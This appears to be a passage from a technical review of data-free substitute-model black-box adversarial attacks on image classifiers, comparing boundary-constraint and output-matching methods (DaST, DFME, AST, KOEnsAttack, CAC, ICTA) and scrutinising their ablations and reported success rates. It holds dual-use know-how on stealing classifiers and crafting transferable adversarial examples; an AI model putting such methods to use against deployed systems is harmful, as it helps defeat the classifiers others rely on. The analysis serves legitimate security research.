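Sun and colleagues train S itself with cross-entropy, plus mean squared error if T returns probabilities. The loss for S has no boundary term and gives every image a weight of 1, so only the choice of X constrains the decision boundary.

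L_sim also relies on S's boundary, since the attacker cannot compute T's. S's boundary is still useful because when S is uncertain about an image that T classifies confidently, T's output indicates which way to move S's boundary. Researchers often use the same approach, called uncertainty sampling, to choose examples for people to label. It misses regions where S is confident but wrong. If T has a boundary in a region that S assigns to a single class, L_sim does not push the generator toward that region.

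To support their argument, Sun and colleagues tracked the distance from the generated images to the boundary during training. With DaST and with Knockoff, which trains S on real images from other sources, the distance usually stayed high and attack success stopped improving. With their own method, the distance stayed lower and attack success kept rising. The methods also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of distance. In an ablation, however, L_sim appeared to help more than L_div.

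### Looking for conflicts between two substitutes

*KOEnsAttack* (Yang, Yin et al., 2025) assumes label-only access and uses two substitutes with different architectures, S₁ and S₂, to find useful images. When S₁ and S₂ give an image different labels, at least one of them must disagree with T and will be corrected by T's label. The attacker knows this before querying T, whereas L_bd singles out disagreements only after T has labelled the image.

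An earlier method, DisGUIDE, trained the generator to produce such conflicts. Yang and colleagues argue that a generator with several objectives doesn't explore the space of images fully. They let it produce ordinary images first and then move each one in small steps:

x ← x + α · sign(∇ₓ D(S₁(x), S₂(x)))

D is the disagreement between the two substitutes' outputs, and α is the step size. This is the same kind of step as in BIM, but Yang and colleagues do not limit the total change, because a training image does not have to look like anything. The printed formula increases the cosine similarity of the two outputs, which would make the substitutes agree. The surrounding text describes the opposite aim, so the formula is presumably missing a minus sign.

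As printed, the generator's loss increases the entropy of the two substitutes' averaged prediction for each image, although Yang and colleagues describe it as a way of spreading the images evenly across the classes. The loss pushes every image towards a point where that averaged prediction gives the classes similar probabilities, so the images may already be close to a boundary before the steps begin.

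When Yang and colleagues added the step that moves the images to a baseline version of the method, the success rate of untargeted PGD examples against a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10 rose from 83.63% to 99.85%. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it rose from 40.04% to 64.54%. The ablation does not include a version that moves the images by the same amount in random directions. Any movement makes the training images more varied, and variety alone might account for part of the gain.

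Searching for conflicts between substitutes also misses the mistakes they share, since an image that S₁ and S₂ misclassify in the same way produces no conflict to prompt a query. Using two different architectures (VGG-13 and Inception-v3) should make shared mistakes less common. The search adds computing time because every step needs gradients from both networks. Yang and colleagues found that attack success kept improving with more steps, and they chose a number that kept the extra time acceptable.

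### Training on adversarial examples

The third approach uses the attack itself to find training images. Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, described an early version, although their paper is mainly about a defence. Their attacker has a small set of labelled images and label-only access to T. Training has two phases:

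1. S trains on the clean images alone. Without this phase S would be so inaccurate that its adversarial examples would lie nowhere near T's boundaries.
2. S then alternates between the clean images and adversarial examples computed on its current version. The attacker sends the adversarial examples to T and trains S on the labels that come back. The clean images stay in the mix because S gets worse at classifying them if it trains on adversarial examples alone.

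The procedure resembles adversarial training, a common defence, except in how it labels the adversarial examples. Adversarial training keeps each example's correct label, so the network learns to classify it correctly. This procedure uses the label that T assigns, so S learns to reproduce T's predictions, including its errors.

On the same line from x to x̂, with S's boundary at 3 units and x̂ at 4, the effect of training depends on where T's boundary is. If it is at 6, T gives x̂ its original label, and training on this label pushes S's boundary outwards. If it is at 1, both models change their label before x̂, so training on T's label does little to move S's boundary inwards. The method therefore mostly corrects boundaries that are too close to the image. These errors are more harmful to an attacker because they produce examples that fool S but not T. If S's boundary is too far away, the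 attacker may miss an example that would have fooled T with a smaller change.

Hosseini and colleagues provide little evidence that this training helps. Their published results against ordinary targets are for a "blind" attacker, who cannot query T and carries out only the first phase. On MNIST, 66% of that attacker's examples transferred to a neural network when the changes reached 10% of the maximum possible, and 78% did at 20%. They say that an attacker who can query T always does better, but they give no figures for these targets.

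They do report results with queries for a target that uses their defence, in which the owner adds a NULL class and trains the target to put adversarial examples there. On a traffic-sign dataset, querying this target with adversarial examples did not help much. The target classified most of them as NULL, so S learned little about the target's other boundaries. On MNIST, none of the examples transferred, with or without queries.

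Wang, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Delving into Data*, brought the idea to the data-free setting a year before DST. They call it adversarial substitute training (AST). In each round, a generator produces images, the attacker computes an adversarial example from each one on the current S, and S trains on both:

L_S = d(T(x), S(x)) + d(T(x̂), S(x̂))

AST queries T twice for every generated image, as L_adv does, but it uses the second output to correct S at x̂ rather than to set a weight on x. If T returns probabilities, AST can also correct S's boundary when it is too far from x. In the example with T's boundary at 1 unit, T should assign the new label a higher probability at x̂ than S does, and the second term penalises this difference even though the labels match.

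The generator in Wang and colleagues' 2021 paper keeps the classes apart by pushing the cosine similarity between S's outputs for images of different classes towards 0, and AST then supplies the images near the boundary. Sun and colleagues object to generating such well-separated classes. Their approach needs only one query per image, but it doesn't directly test whether an example computed on S fools T.

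Wang and colleagues justify AST by saying that adversarial changes are small, so adversarial examples must lie near the decision boundary. But the perturbation bound only guarantees that a successful example is no further past the boundary than the bound itself. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so its examples can end up well inside the wrong class.

In their ablation, they add the method's components one at a time, ending with AST. The table shows the attack success rates (%) before and after they added AST.

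| Attack and access | MNIST, before | MNIST, with AST | CIFAR-100, before | CIFAR-100, with AST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, probabilities | 62.82 | 66.31 | 31.27 | 35.48 |
| Untargeted, labels | 28.20 | 31.74 | 19.94 | 23.48 |
| Targeted, probabilities | 54.01 | 59.29 | 14.89 | 17.23 |
| Targeted, labels | 22.48 | 25.56 | 11.03 | 12.47 |

AST helps in every case, by 1.4 to 5.3 percentage points. The earlier steps, which control the class and variety of the generated images, help far more. For untargeted attacks on MNIST with probabilities, they raise the rate from 29.42% to 62.82%. Some of AST's gain may come from more data, because it doubles the number of images that S trains on in each round, and Wang and colleagues report no control with the same number of extra ordinary images.

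Another experiment by Wang and colleagues raises doubts about the role of nearness to the boundary. They compared AST with PGD examples and AST with FGSM examples on MNIST, using four attacks to test each substitute. They conclude that the choice makes no obvious difference, but FGSM seems to work better. Although it is the weaker algorithm, training with it gave the higher success rate in at least 12 of 16 comparisons. For targeted BIM attacks with probabilities, the rates were 67.29% with FGSM and 44.82% with PGD. Perhaps FGSM examples stay closer to the boundary because FGSM takes a single step, but nobody measured the distances.

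The paper's most direct evidence about boundaries is a set of t-SNE plots, which project a model's internal features into two dimensions. The boundary between two CIFAR-10 classes looks more similar in S and T when the plots include adversarial examples. But t-SNE distorts distances, and a boundary drawn on such a plot may not match the one in image space.

### A difference of emphasis

Wang and colleagues criticised DaST in 2021 for training its substitute only to match T's outputs, without recovering T's decision boundary. But the term that AST adds is DaST's distance applied to different inputs. Zhang and colleagues' two boundary terms are the same distance with a larger weight, and Sun and colleagues train S by ordinary output matching. Under probability access, Zhang and colleagues' loss, the AST loss and the plain output-matching loss would all be zero for a substitute that reproduced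 T's probabilities exactly.

The output-matching methods DaST and MetaDFME also resemble boundary-constraint methods, because they steer their generators towards inputs on which S and the target model disagree. Whether this counts as a boundary constraint depends largely on what the researchers intended. In practice, the two families differ mostly in which errors they train S to correct first.

That difference can still be large. A substitute with limited capacity and a limited query budget will always make some errors, and w and X determine which ones. Shao and colleagues' large gains on CIFAR-100 came from changing X alone.

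One term in KOEnsAttack does not fit the common formula. Besides matching T's labels, the two substitutes train on an orthogonality loss:

L_ol = | cos( M(S₁(x)), M(S₂(x)) ) |

M removes the logit of the class that T returned and keeps the others. The loss is lowest when the two vectors of remaining logits are at right angles, which means the substitutes rank the other classes in unrelated ways. T's output only determines which logit M removes. If both substitutes reproduced T's logits exactly, their vectors would be identical and the loss would be at its maximum, so L_ol directly penalizes output matching.

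Yang and colleagues reason that if both substitutes have boundaries like T's but differ from each other as much as possible, an example that fools both will probably fool T. Taken literally, the two conditions conflict, since two boundaries that both coincide with T's also coincide with each other. Under label-only access, both conditions can be partly met, because T's labels leave the logits of the other classes largely undetermined. Without the moving step, adding L_ol raised the untargeted success rate on CIFAR-10 from 83.63% to 89.37%. With the moving step, L_ol added only 0.04 percentage points on CIFAR-10 but raised the rate on Tiny ImageNet from 64.54% to 78.23%.

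## When matching outputs matches boundaries, and the reverse

If S and T return the same probabilities for every input, they also have the same top class, so their decision boundaries coincide. Their gradients coincide too, so Zhou and colleagues' argument for DaST is sound for a perfect copy. A trained substitute's outputs are only close to T's, so the guarantee needs to be restated for that case.

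### How close the outputs have to be

Suppose that at some input every output of S is within e of the corresponding output of T, and that S's top class c leads every other class j by more than 2e. T's probability for c is at most e below S's, and its probability for j is at most e above S's:

T_c ≥ S_c − e > S_j + e ≥ T_j

So c is also T's top class. For example, with e = 0.1 and two classes, if S returns (0.90, 0.10), T gives the first class at least 0.80 and the second at most 0.20, so the labels agree. If S returns (0.55, 0.45), its lead is only 0.10, and T could return (0.45, 0.55), which reverses the label.

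The training losses give similar conditions. By Pinsker's inequality, the labels agree wherever S's lead exceeds √(2·KL), where KL is the divergence at that input. For a divergence of 0.02, this bound guarantees agreement only where S's lead exceeds 0.20. Under label-only access, a cross-entropy below 0.69 guarantees that the labels agree at that input, although T's probabilities remain unknown.

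The guarantee fails in a band around the decision boundary, where the probabilities of the top two classes are too close. The band is narrower when the outputs change more steeply. For example, suppose a target has a single input x and gives its first class the probability σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). With an output gap of 0.1, the band runs from x = −0.41 to x = 0.41. For a target ten times as steep, σ(10x), it runs from −0.04 to 0.04.

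An adversarial example that only just crosses S's boundary falls inside the band, and pushing it further can move it out of the band. This fits what *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) describes as widely acknowledged, that examples S misclassifies with high confidence transfer better than examples changed as little as possible.

The bound e also has to hold at the adversarial example x̂, and training doesn't ensure this. Output matching lowers the average gap over the training inputs, and an average of 0.01 over 1,000 inputs still allows a gap of 1 at ten of them. The attack makes a large gap at x̂ more likely, because it searches for inputs that S misclassifies, and some of these are inputs where S has copied T badly. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) therefore analyses transfer using the largest gap between the two models' losses in a small neighbourhood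 of x̂.

Close outputs don't guarantee similar gradients either. If T(x) = σ(x) and S(x) = σ(x) + 0.01 · sin(1000x), the outputs never differ by more than 0.01. But the slope of the added sine term reaches 10, while T's slope never exceeds 0.25, so S's gradient has the opposite sign to T's at almost half of all inputs.

### The same boundary with different outputs

Two models can have identical boundaries but different outputs. Let T = σ(x) and S = σ(10x). Both models change label at x = 0, but at x = 0.2, T returns 0.55 and S returns 0.88. Output matching would penalise this gap of 0.33, even though it doesn't change the direction of an attack. Both models' gradients are positive, so an attack on either would reduce x.

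The extra steepness can still stop an attack from starting. At x = 5, T returns 0.993 and has a usable gradient, but S returns a value so close to 1 that single-precision arithmetic rounds it to 1, and the computed gradient of its loss can be exactly zero. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) uses the term gradient masking for defences that leave a model's boundary roughly in place but damage its gradients. Here the damaged gradients are in S, and they hinder the attacker. Label-only training carries some of this risk because it pushes S to be more confident than T.

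When the input has more than one value, the gradient's direction also matters. The lead of one class over another is zero everywhere on the boundary between them, so wherever the boundary is smooth and the lead's gradient isn't zero, the gradient is perpendicular to the boundary. If S and T share the boundary and have the same classes on each side, their gradients point the same way at those points. The shared boundary doesn't determine the gradients farther away, where the image an attack starts from lies.

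Two models can share a decision boundary but have gradients that point in different directions. For example, let an input consist of two numbers, u and v. T's lead, measured in logits, is u, and S's lead is u · e^(3v). Because e^(3v) is always positive, both models change label exactly where u = 0. But at the starting point (1, 0), their gradients are 72 degrees apart.

| Attack starting from (1, 0) | Distance from the start when it reaches the boundary |
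|---|---|
| Straight along T's gradient | 1.00 |
| Many small steps, each along S's current gradient | 1.80 |
| One straight step along S's gradient | 3.16 |

With a perturbation bound of 2, the single-step attack fails but the attack with many small steps succeeds, because S's gradient turns towards T's as u shrinks. Any point that fools S also fools T, so the difference in gradients affects only whether the attack finds such a point within the bound.

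*The Scissors Effect* (2026) provides some evidence that gradients along the attack's whole path matter more than the gradient at the start. It tests ImageNet classifiers with an attack that randomly resizes the image at each step. Gradient agreement at the unperturbed image did not track whether resizing changed the attack's outcome for any of the eight pairs of models, but agreement averaged over the path did for all eight. This association was modest (0.22), and T's margin summed along the path had a stronger association with the change in outcome (0.34).

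### Swapped classes and targeted attacks

Copying where a class ends doesn't guarantee that targeted attacks will work. Suppose an image belongs to class A, and T has class B to the right of A and class C to the left. S places both edges of A correctly but swaps B and C. Every example that leaves A on S also leaves A on T, so untargeted attacks always transfer. But an attacker who wants T to output B will move the image left, where S has B, and the attack will always fail because T has C there.

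S and T have the same decision boundary in this example, if "boundary" means only the set of points where the label changes. A useful boundary constraint must therefore also match which class lies on each side. T's labels for a few images beyond the edges of A would reveal the swap.

Let R be the set of all inputs within the perturbation bound of an image. If S and T give the same label to every input in R, then any x̂ in R that S labels as the attacker's chosen class gets that label from T too, whatever the two models' probabilities or gradients. So when S copies T's boundaries and its targeted examples still fail, the match must be only partial. High fidelity on test images doesn't rule this out, because R contains vastly more inputs than any test set can sample.

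For an untargeted attack to transfer, T only has to misclassify the inputs that S misclassifies. In the earlier case, where S's boundary is at 3 units and T's is at 1, every example along the line that fools S also fools T, provided that T doesn't change back to the correct class further out. But an example computed on T that stops at 2 units doesn't fool S.

### A guarantee from local distillation

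Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, train S to agree with T around a single image x, and they offer a proof that the attack will succeed. The method, CAC, works as follows:

1. From 10,000 images, the attacker picks the 299 closest to x, adds x itself and has T label all 300.
2. S trains on these labels with cross-entropy.
3. The attacker computes an adversarial example z₁ on S, changing no pixel by more than δ, and submits it to T.
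4. If T gives z₁ the same wrong class as S, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise the attacker adds z₁ and T's label to the training set, retrains S and searches again in a smaller region around z₁.

The attack begins with x itself, and the radius of each new region is t times the distance between the last two examples, with t slightly below 1. Chistyakova and Pautov use t = 0.99 and δ = 0.125, with pixel values between 0 and 1. They describe the training as knowledge distillation, but adding adversarial examples labeled by T also makes it a boundary constraint, much like the second phase of Hosseini and colleagues' procedure.

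The proof makes three assumptions:

- S gives every training image T's label, with a lead of more than 2h.
- If no pixel changes by more than r, none of S's outputs changes by more than γr.
- In every round, the attack on S finds an adversarial example inside the current region.

Successive examples get closer together until they are less than h/γ apart. S's outputs at the new and previous examples then differ by less than h. The margin argument applies again, this time to one model at two inputs, so S gives both examples the same label. That label is wrong, because the attack on S succeeded. Since S trained on the previous example, its label there matches T's, so T had already misclassified that example.

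The proof depends almost entirely on the third assumption, that the attack on S always succeeds. If T classifies every input within δ of x correctly, no adversarial example exists, so at least one assumption must fail. If S still fits T's labels and satisfies the bound on its outputs, S must also give the correct label throughout any sufficiently small region around the last example, so the attack on S finds no adversarial example there. Assuming that the attack always succeeds therefore amounts to assuming that T is vulnerable near x. The attacker also learns little from the proof, since they have already seen T's label for the previous example.

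Chistyakova and Pautov argue that a suitable choice of S can satisfy the three assumptions and that an attacker can check them in practice. But if the target is robust around x, no choice of S can satisfy all three indefinitely. The paper lists relying less on the third assumption as future work.

The proof probably had little bearing on Chistyakova and Pautov's experiments. Their attack has a budget of 500 queries. It uses 300 for the first training set and generates ten adversarial examples per round, which leaves about 20 rounds. At t = 0.99, the guaranteed reduction over 20 rounds is 18%. The guarantee would apply within 20 rounds only if h/γ were above roughly 0.10, and h/γ cannot exceed 0.125 because S has to be confident at x and still change its label within δ of x. They give no values for h or γ.

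CAC found adversarial examples for all 100 test images in each of eight combinations of dataset, target and access. Several competing attacks also succeeded on every image in some of these tests, but usually with larger changes. Against an ImageNet ResNet-50 that returned only labels, CAC's largest pixel change averaged 0.153, compared with 0.180 for the closest competitor. Since 0.153 is more than δ, some of these examples must lie outside the region the proof covers. This may be because each batch of attacks starts from randomly shifted copies of x.

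### Boundaries and gradients as explanations of transfer

CAC relies on label agreement near one image. More general accounts of transfer focus on either how close the models' boundaries are or how similar their gradients are. Much of the evidence comes from models trained on their own labelled data, without queries to T, so applying it to substitutes is partly an inference.

Tramèr and colleagues explain transfer by the distance between boundaries. They measure the distance from an image to each model's boundary in a fixed direction and take the difference. An adversarial example that passes S's boundary by more than this difference also reaches T's. This condition is an image-space counterpart of the requirement that S's lead exceed 2e. They found that the two boundaries were usually closer to each other than to the image. But they also built a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples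 did not transfer between linear and quadratic models, even though both models were accurate and vulnerable.

*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021) discusses two objections to this account. The first is that targeted and untargeted attacks transfer at different rates, although similar boundaries should produce similar labels. The second is that transfer rates change when the two models swap roles, although similarity is symmetric. Both are evidence against the claim that the boundaries coincide exactly, with the same classes on each side. Boundaries that match only partly can produce both effects, as the examples with swapped classes and with boundaries at 1 and 3 units show.

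Katzir and Elovici focus on individual examples. An example that fools S transfers to T if one of T's boundaries separates it from the original image. This is true almost by definition, so it doesn't help an attacker choose how to train S. To see whether an attacker could predict transfer, they trained 100 MNIST targets that differed from S only in their random starting weights. They then made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 digit images and measured the share of targets each example fooled. The standard deviation of this share was 0.02 among examples from the same image and 0.18 across all examples, so transfer depended far more on the image than on the perturbation.

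They conclude that an attacker cannot reliably predict whether a given example will fool a particular target. But their attack algorithm produces examples very close to S's boundary, where even a small difference between the models can change the label, so this conclusion may be too pessimistic for examples that S misclassifies with a large margin.

Demontis and colleagues start from gradients. If T's loss is roughly linear near the image, a perturbation of length ε along S's gradient raises it by

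ΔL ≈ ε · ‖∇L_T‖ · cos θ

where ‖∇L_T‖ is the length of T's gradient and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. A white-box attack on T has cos θ = 1. In the example with u and v, cos θ is 0.32 at the start, which is why a single step on S had to be 3.16 times as long. Demontis and colleagues also expect better transfer when T's gradient is large and when S's loss changes little from one training set to another.

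Aligned gradients don't guarantee that an attack transfers. If S's lead is u and T's is u + 5, their gradients point the same way everywhere, but lowering u from 1 to -1 fools S and leaves T with a lead of 4. Attacks can also transfer without close alignment. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found that the gradients of different models were almost at right angles, and attributed untargeted transfer partly to the models' decision regions.

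*TRS* (2021) connects the two accounts through smoothness, meaning how slowly a model's gradient changes between inputs. Two sufficiently jagged boundaries can be arbitrarily close while the models' gradients are at right angles almost everywhere, but smoothness limits this. *TRS* proves a lower bound on transfer that rises with smoothness and gradient similarity. However, the bound uses the lowest similarity at any input, so a single input where the gradients are badly aligned can make it uninformative.

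There is also an upper bound on transfer, which *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) restates for untargeted attacks. The bound multiplies the perturbation size and the gradient size by 1 + √((1 + s)/2), where s is the gradient similarity. This factor falls by less than 15%, from 2 when the gradients point in the same direction to 1.71 when they are at right angles. Making gradients dissimilar therefore does little to limit transfer unless the gradients are also small and change slowly.

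But a smoother S isn't always better. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) gave S varying amounts of adversarial training. Light training raised attack success and heavier training lowered it. They attribute this to a trade-off in which adversarial training makes S smoother but moves its gradients away from T's.

Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) found a related pattern on ImageNet in *RobustBlack*. Computing the attacks on robust models instead of ordinary ones lowered success against an ordinary ResNet-50 by 35 percentage points on average, but raised it by about 6 points against robust targets. They also note that the original evidence for both boundary similarity and gradient similarity came from FGSM attacks on undefended models. In a stricter test that limited each pixel's change to 4/255, one of the strongest transfer attacks succeeded 87.39% of the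 time against an ordinary target but only 2.17% of the time against a defended one.

Output matching may also help by making the substitute smoother, which has little to do with copying T's boundary. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) describes training a model further so that its outputs match another model's. On 1,000 ImageNet images, this made the model's loss gradients smaller, especially at inputs that PGD had already perturbed. The paper links the effect to soft labels, meaning full probability vectors. If the same happens in substitute training, matching T's probabilities could suppress ripples that barely change the substitute's outputs but ruin its gradients.

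## What the untargeted results show

Zhang and colleagues, whose loss adds two boundary terms to output matching, report untargeted success rates more than 50 percentage points above those of earlier data-free methods. Their ablation suggests that most of this lead has causes other than the boundary terms, so the lead does not clearly show that attackers should prefer copying T's decision boundary to copying its probabilities alone.

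### A lead of 56 points

In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues attacked a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 and used the smaller ResNet-18 as S. Every method had probability access and 250,000 queries, and the attacks could change each pixel by at most 8/255. They counted only images that T classified correctly before the attack. BIM examples from their substitute succeeded 99.32% of the time, compared with 43.33% for DFME and 34.75% for DaST.

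The table gives their untargeted BIM rates (%) with probability access on three datasets. SVHN consists of photographed house numbers.

| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues' augmentation | 27.72 | 33.38 | 39.12 |
| Knockoff | 26.94 | 31.98 | 37.61 |
| DaST | 29.29 | 34.75 | 40.34 |
| AST | 25.79 | 31.53 | 36.63 |
| DFME | 37.54 | 43.33 | 48.73 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 76.37 | 99.32 | 94.53 |

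Methods that use boundary constraints didn't consistently score higher than those that only match outputs. Papernot and colleagues' augmentation and AST, from Wang and colleagues' 2021 paper, both use boundary constraints, but they scored below DaST and DFME, which only match outputs, on all three datasets.

AST's ranking also depends on the attack. With PGD instead of BIM, it beat DaST on all three datasets. When Wang and colleagues tested AST again in 2022 with PGD, it beat DaST on six of nine targets, with differences ranging from −2.3 to +5.3 percentage points. Adversarial training images therefore seem to help a little in some settings, but no effect in these tests is close to 56 points.

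Each of the five baseline rates in the table rises by 5.0 to 5.8 points from SVHN to CIFAR-10, and by 5.1 to 5.7 points from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100. Five different methods would not normally respond so evenly to a change of dataset, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain why these did. The comparison also lacks a rate for random noise or for an untrained substitute, so it is unclear how much of a 30% success rate comes from training S.

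### Removing one term at a time

Zhang and colleagues' ablation removes three components in turn. L_bd gives extra weight to images on which S and T disagree. L_adv gives extra weight to images whose adversarial examples get the same label from both. The entropy term in the generator's loss keeps the generated images evenly spread across the classes. The table shows attack success rates (%).

| Version | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
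|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 77.13 | 99.26 | 94.36 |
| Without L_bd | 73.69 | 96.02 | 91.58 |
| Without L_adv | 74.06 | 97.34 | 90.12 |
| Without the entropy term | 72.45 | 93.78 | 90.16 |

On CIFAR-10, removing L_bd lowers the result by 3.2 points and removing L_adv lowers it by 1.9. Removing the entropy term, which is unrelated to the decision boundary, lowers it by 5.5. If the effects of the two boundary terms are additive, a version without either would reach about 94.1%, still about 51 points above DFME.

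A version without either term would be plain output matching on the same generated images, so it would be the most useful comparison. Zhang and colleagues write that removing both terms leads to poor performance, but their ablation only removes one at a time. They refer readers to supplementary material for some other experiments, but the conference's page for their work lists only the paper and its citation.

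The combined effect of the two terms could exceed 5 points. Both increase the weight of the same distance, often for the same images, so each may partly compensate when the other is removed. But they can raise an image's weight from 1 to 3 at most, which seems unlikely to explain most of a 56-point gap.

The terms don't appear to have a large effect that is hidden on CIFAR-10 by success rates close to 100%. Percentage points could understate their value there, since removing L_bd raises the failure rate from 0.74% to 3.98%, more than five times as high. SVHN is a better test because the full method still fails on 22.87% of images. Removing L_bd raises that to 26.31%, a relative increase of about 15%.

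The figures for L_adv are also uncertain because the term doubles the number of queries per image, and Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they held the number of queries or the number of images constant. If they held the number of queries constant, the gain from L_adv justified the extra queries per image. If they held the number of images constant, the version without L_adv used half as many queries, and an attacker might have used the remaining queries on new images.

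The remaining difference is how they produce the images. Their generator doesn't compete with S, it starts afresh in every epoch, and its architecture comes from the image generator StyleGAN. No experiment in the paper tests these changes separately, but together they probably explain most of the lead.

### How the gap changes with the query budget

The choice of 250,000 queries strongly affects the comparison. In a longer run on CIFAR-10, DFME reached 97.8%, almost the same as the 98.0% that Zhang and colleagues' method reached with 60,000 queries. Zhang and colleagues give two budgets for that DFME run, 4 million and 400 million queries. The 4 million figure is more likely, because they say elsewhere that their method needs only 3.75% of DFME's budget, and the 150,000 queries in their plot are 3.75% of 4 million.

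When DFME was given 4 million queries, 16 times the budget of the main comparison, its success rate rose by 54 points. DFME uses many of its queries to estimate gradients for the generator. At MAZE's 2,048 queries per round, a budget of 250,000 would cover only about 122 rounds of training. Zhang and colleagues' generator learns from S alone, so training it uses no queries.

More queries did not close the gap completely on MNIST. The table shows untargeted success rates (%) with probability access.

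| Method | Queries | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaST | 20,000 | 25.36 | 29.56 | 29.14 |
| DaST | 10 million | 55.64 | 58.55 | 55.89 |
| DFME | 20,000 | 54.16 | 70.18 | 66.32 |
| DFME | 10 million | 58.44 | 90.36 | 75.88 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10,000 | 60.45 | 97.46 | 80.76 |

DFME used 1,000 times as many queries and was still 7 points behind with BIM, but only 2 points behind with FGSM. Zhang and colleagues report the same three rates for their own method with 20,000 queries, so one set of runs probably appears under both budgets.

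The evidence is therefore stronger for the savings in queries than for the lead in attack success. Label-only results show the same pattern. On CIFAR-100, Yang and colleagues report an untargeted success rate of 98.12% with 4 million queries. This is only 1.02 points higher than DisGUIDE's rate, but their method used 6 million fewer queries.

### Better images compared with boundary terms

Meng and colleagues gave every method a larger budget, 2 million queries for CIFAR-10 and 3 million for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Their method, Inter-Class Topology Alignment (ICTA), takes its images from the procedure that Shao and colleagues developed for LCA. It matches T's outputs on those images and on strongly perturbed copies of them, so it also constrains the decision boundary. DaST, DST and LCA only match outputs. The table gives untargeted PGD rates (%) with probability access.

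| Target model | DaST | DST | LCA | Zhang and colleagues | ICTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 53.29 | 55.15 | 97.01 | 95.84 | 96.48 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 64.22 | 71.26 | 97.30 | 97.54 | 99.19 |
| CIFAR-10, GoogLeNet | 26.48 | 38.64 | 94.82 | 67.24 | 97.32 |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 | 57.94 | 65.85 | 97.01 | 97.78 | 99.63 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 47.40 | 59.46 | 96.49 | 91.18 | 99.25 |
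| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 16.11 | 32.51 | 67.56 | 78.82 | 94.80 |
| Tiny ImageNet, VGG-19 | 9.81 | 33.52 | 70.58 | 65.01 | 93.39 |

Better images can matter more than a boundary term. LCA has no such term, yet it beats Zhang and colleagues' method on four of the seven targets. On Tiny ImageNet, it leads by 70.58% to 65.01% against the VGG-19 but trails by 11 points against the ResNet-50. LCA and DaST both only match outputs, and the gap between them is much wider, at 33 to 68 points.

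LCA's images probably work better because they look like real photographs of the right classes. Nearness to T's decision boundary is unlikely to be the reason, since LCA starts from images chosen for being far from it. The realism comes from Stable Diffusion, whereas Zhang and colleagues train a generator from scratch, so LCA has the benefit of much more outside knowledge in this comparison.

These scores may also understate the performance of Zhang and colleagues' method. Meng and colleagues say they retrained every method, but two of their three rates for Zhang and colleagues' method against the CIFAR-100 ResNet-50 (83.69% with FGSM and 94.53% with BIM) are identical to those in the original paper, which used 250,000 queries rather than 3 million.

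ICTA and LCA use the same source of images, so comparing them is a fairer test of whether a boundary constraint helps. ICTA's advantage over LCA ranges from −0.5 to +2.8 points on the five CIFAR targets, but it is 23 and 27 points on Tiny ImageNet. The Tiny ImageNet results are the best untargeted evidence that constraining the boundary helps, and they occur where output matching leaves much room for improvement.

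The two methods also use different distances, though. LCA uses squared error, while ICTA uses the distance from DIST, a knowledge-distillation method that compares the pattern of the models' probabilities rather than their exact values. Meng's *Inter-Class Topology Alignment for Efficient Black-Box Substitute Attack* repeats the comparison in its supplement, against a ResNet-50 with diffusion-generated images and squared error. ICTA still leads, but the supplement shows the results only as a plot.

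An ablation in the main paper separates the effect of the distance from that of the added term. Meng and colleagues don't name the target model used in the ablation, but the final version's rates match those for a CIFAR-100 ResNet-50 attacked with a substitute that had all of T's real training data. The table shows untargeted success rates (%).

| Loss for S | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
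| Squared error, original images only | 79.48 | 95.37 | 96.38 |
| DIST, original images only | 82.85 | 98.30 | 98.80 |
| Three versions that add perturbed copies | 84.35–86.76 | 98.43–99.22 | 99.06–99.61 |

Plain squared-error matching already reaches a 96.38% success rate with PGD, so a boundary constraint could add at most 3.6 points. Replacing squared error with DIST adds 2.4 points, and using DIST for both the original and the perturbed images adds another 0.7, reaching 99.50%. Each rate comes from at least 1,000 adversarial examples. With exactly 1,000, the standard error of a 99% success rate is about 0.3 points, so some of the differences in the last column may be due to chance.

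The 96.38% from real data is also almost the same as the 96.49% that LCA reaches with synthetic images against a CIFAR-100 ResNet-50. For untargeted attacks on this kind of target, a boundary term can add very little to output matching on suitable images.

### The same method in different papers

Researchers often compare a new method with their own runs of older ones, and the results of those runs can differ widely between groups. The table shows the success rates (%) of untargeted PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 with probability access. All three groups limited each pixel's change to 8/255.

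| Tested in | Queries | DaST | DFME | Zhang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* | 150,000 | 8.32 | 17.89 | 50.72 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 250,000 | 27.47 | 40.69 | 99.02 |
| Meng and colleagues | 2 million | 64.22 | – | 97.54 |

DaST's rate rises from 8.32% to 64.22% as the query budget grows, and the larger budget probably explains much of the increase. The budget can't explain the last column, because Zhang and colleagues report that their method, using BIM, reached 98.0% after 60,000 queries, but in the diffusion experiment it reached only 56.83% after 150,000. Differences in code, settings or targets evidently matter as much here as the choice of method.

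The success rate also depends heavily on the target model. In Meng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, DaST's success rate was 64.22% against a ResNet-34 and 26.48% against a GoogLeNet. The substitute's architecture has a similar effect. Wang and colleagues attacked one CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with five DaST substitutes, and the success rate ranged from 23.48% with a VGG-16 substitute to 49.36% with a ResNet-34.

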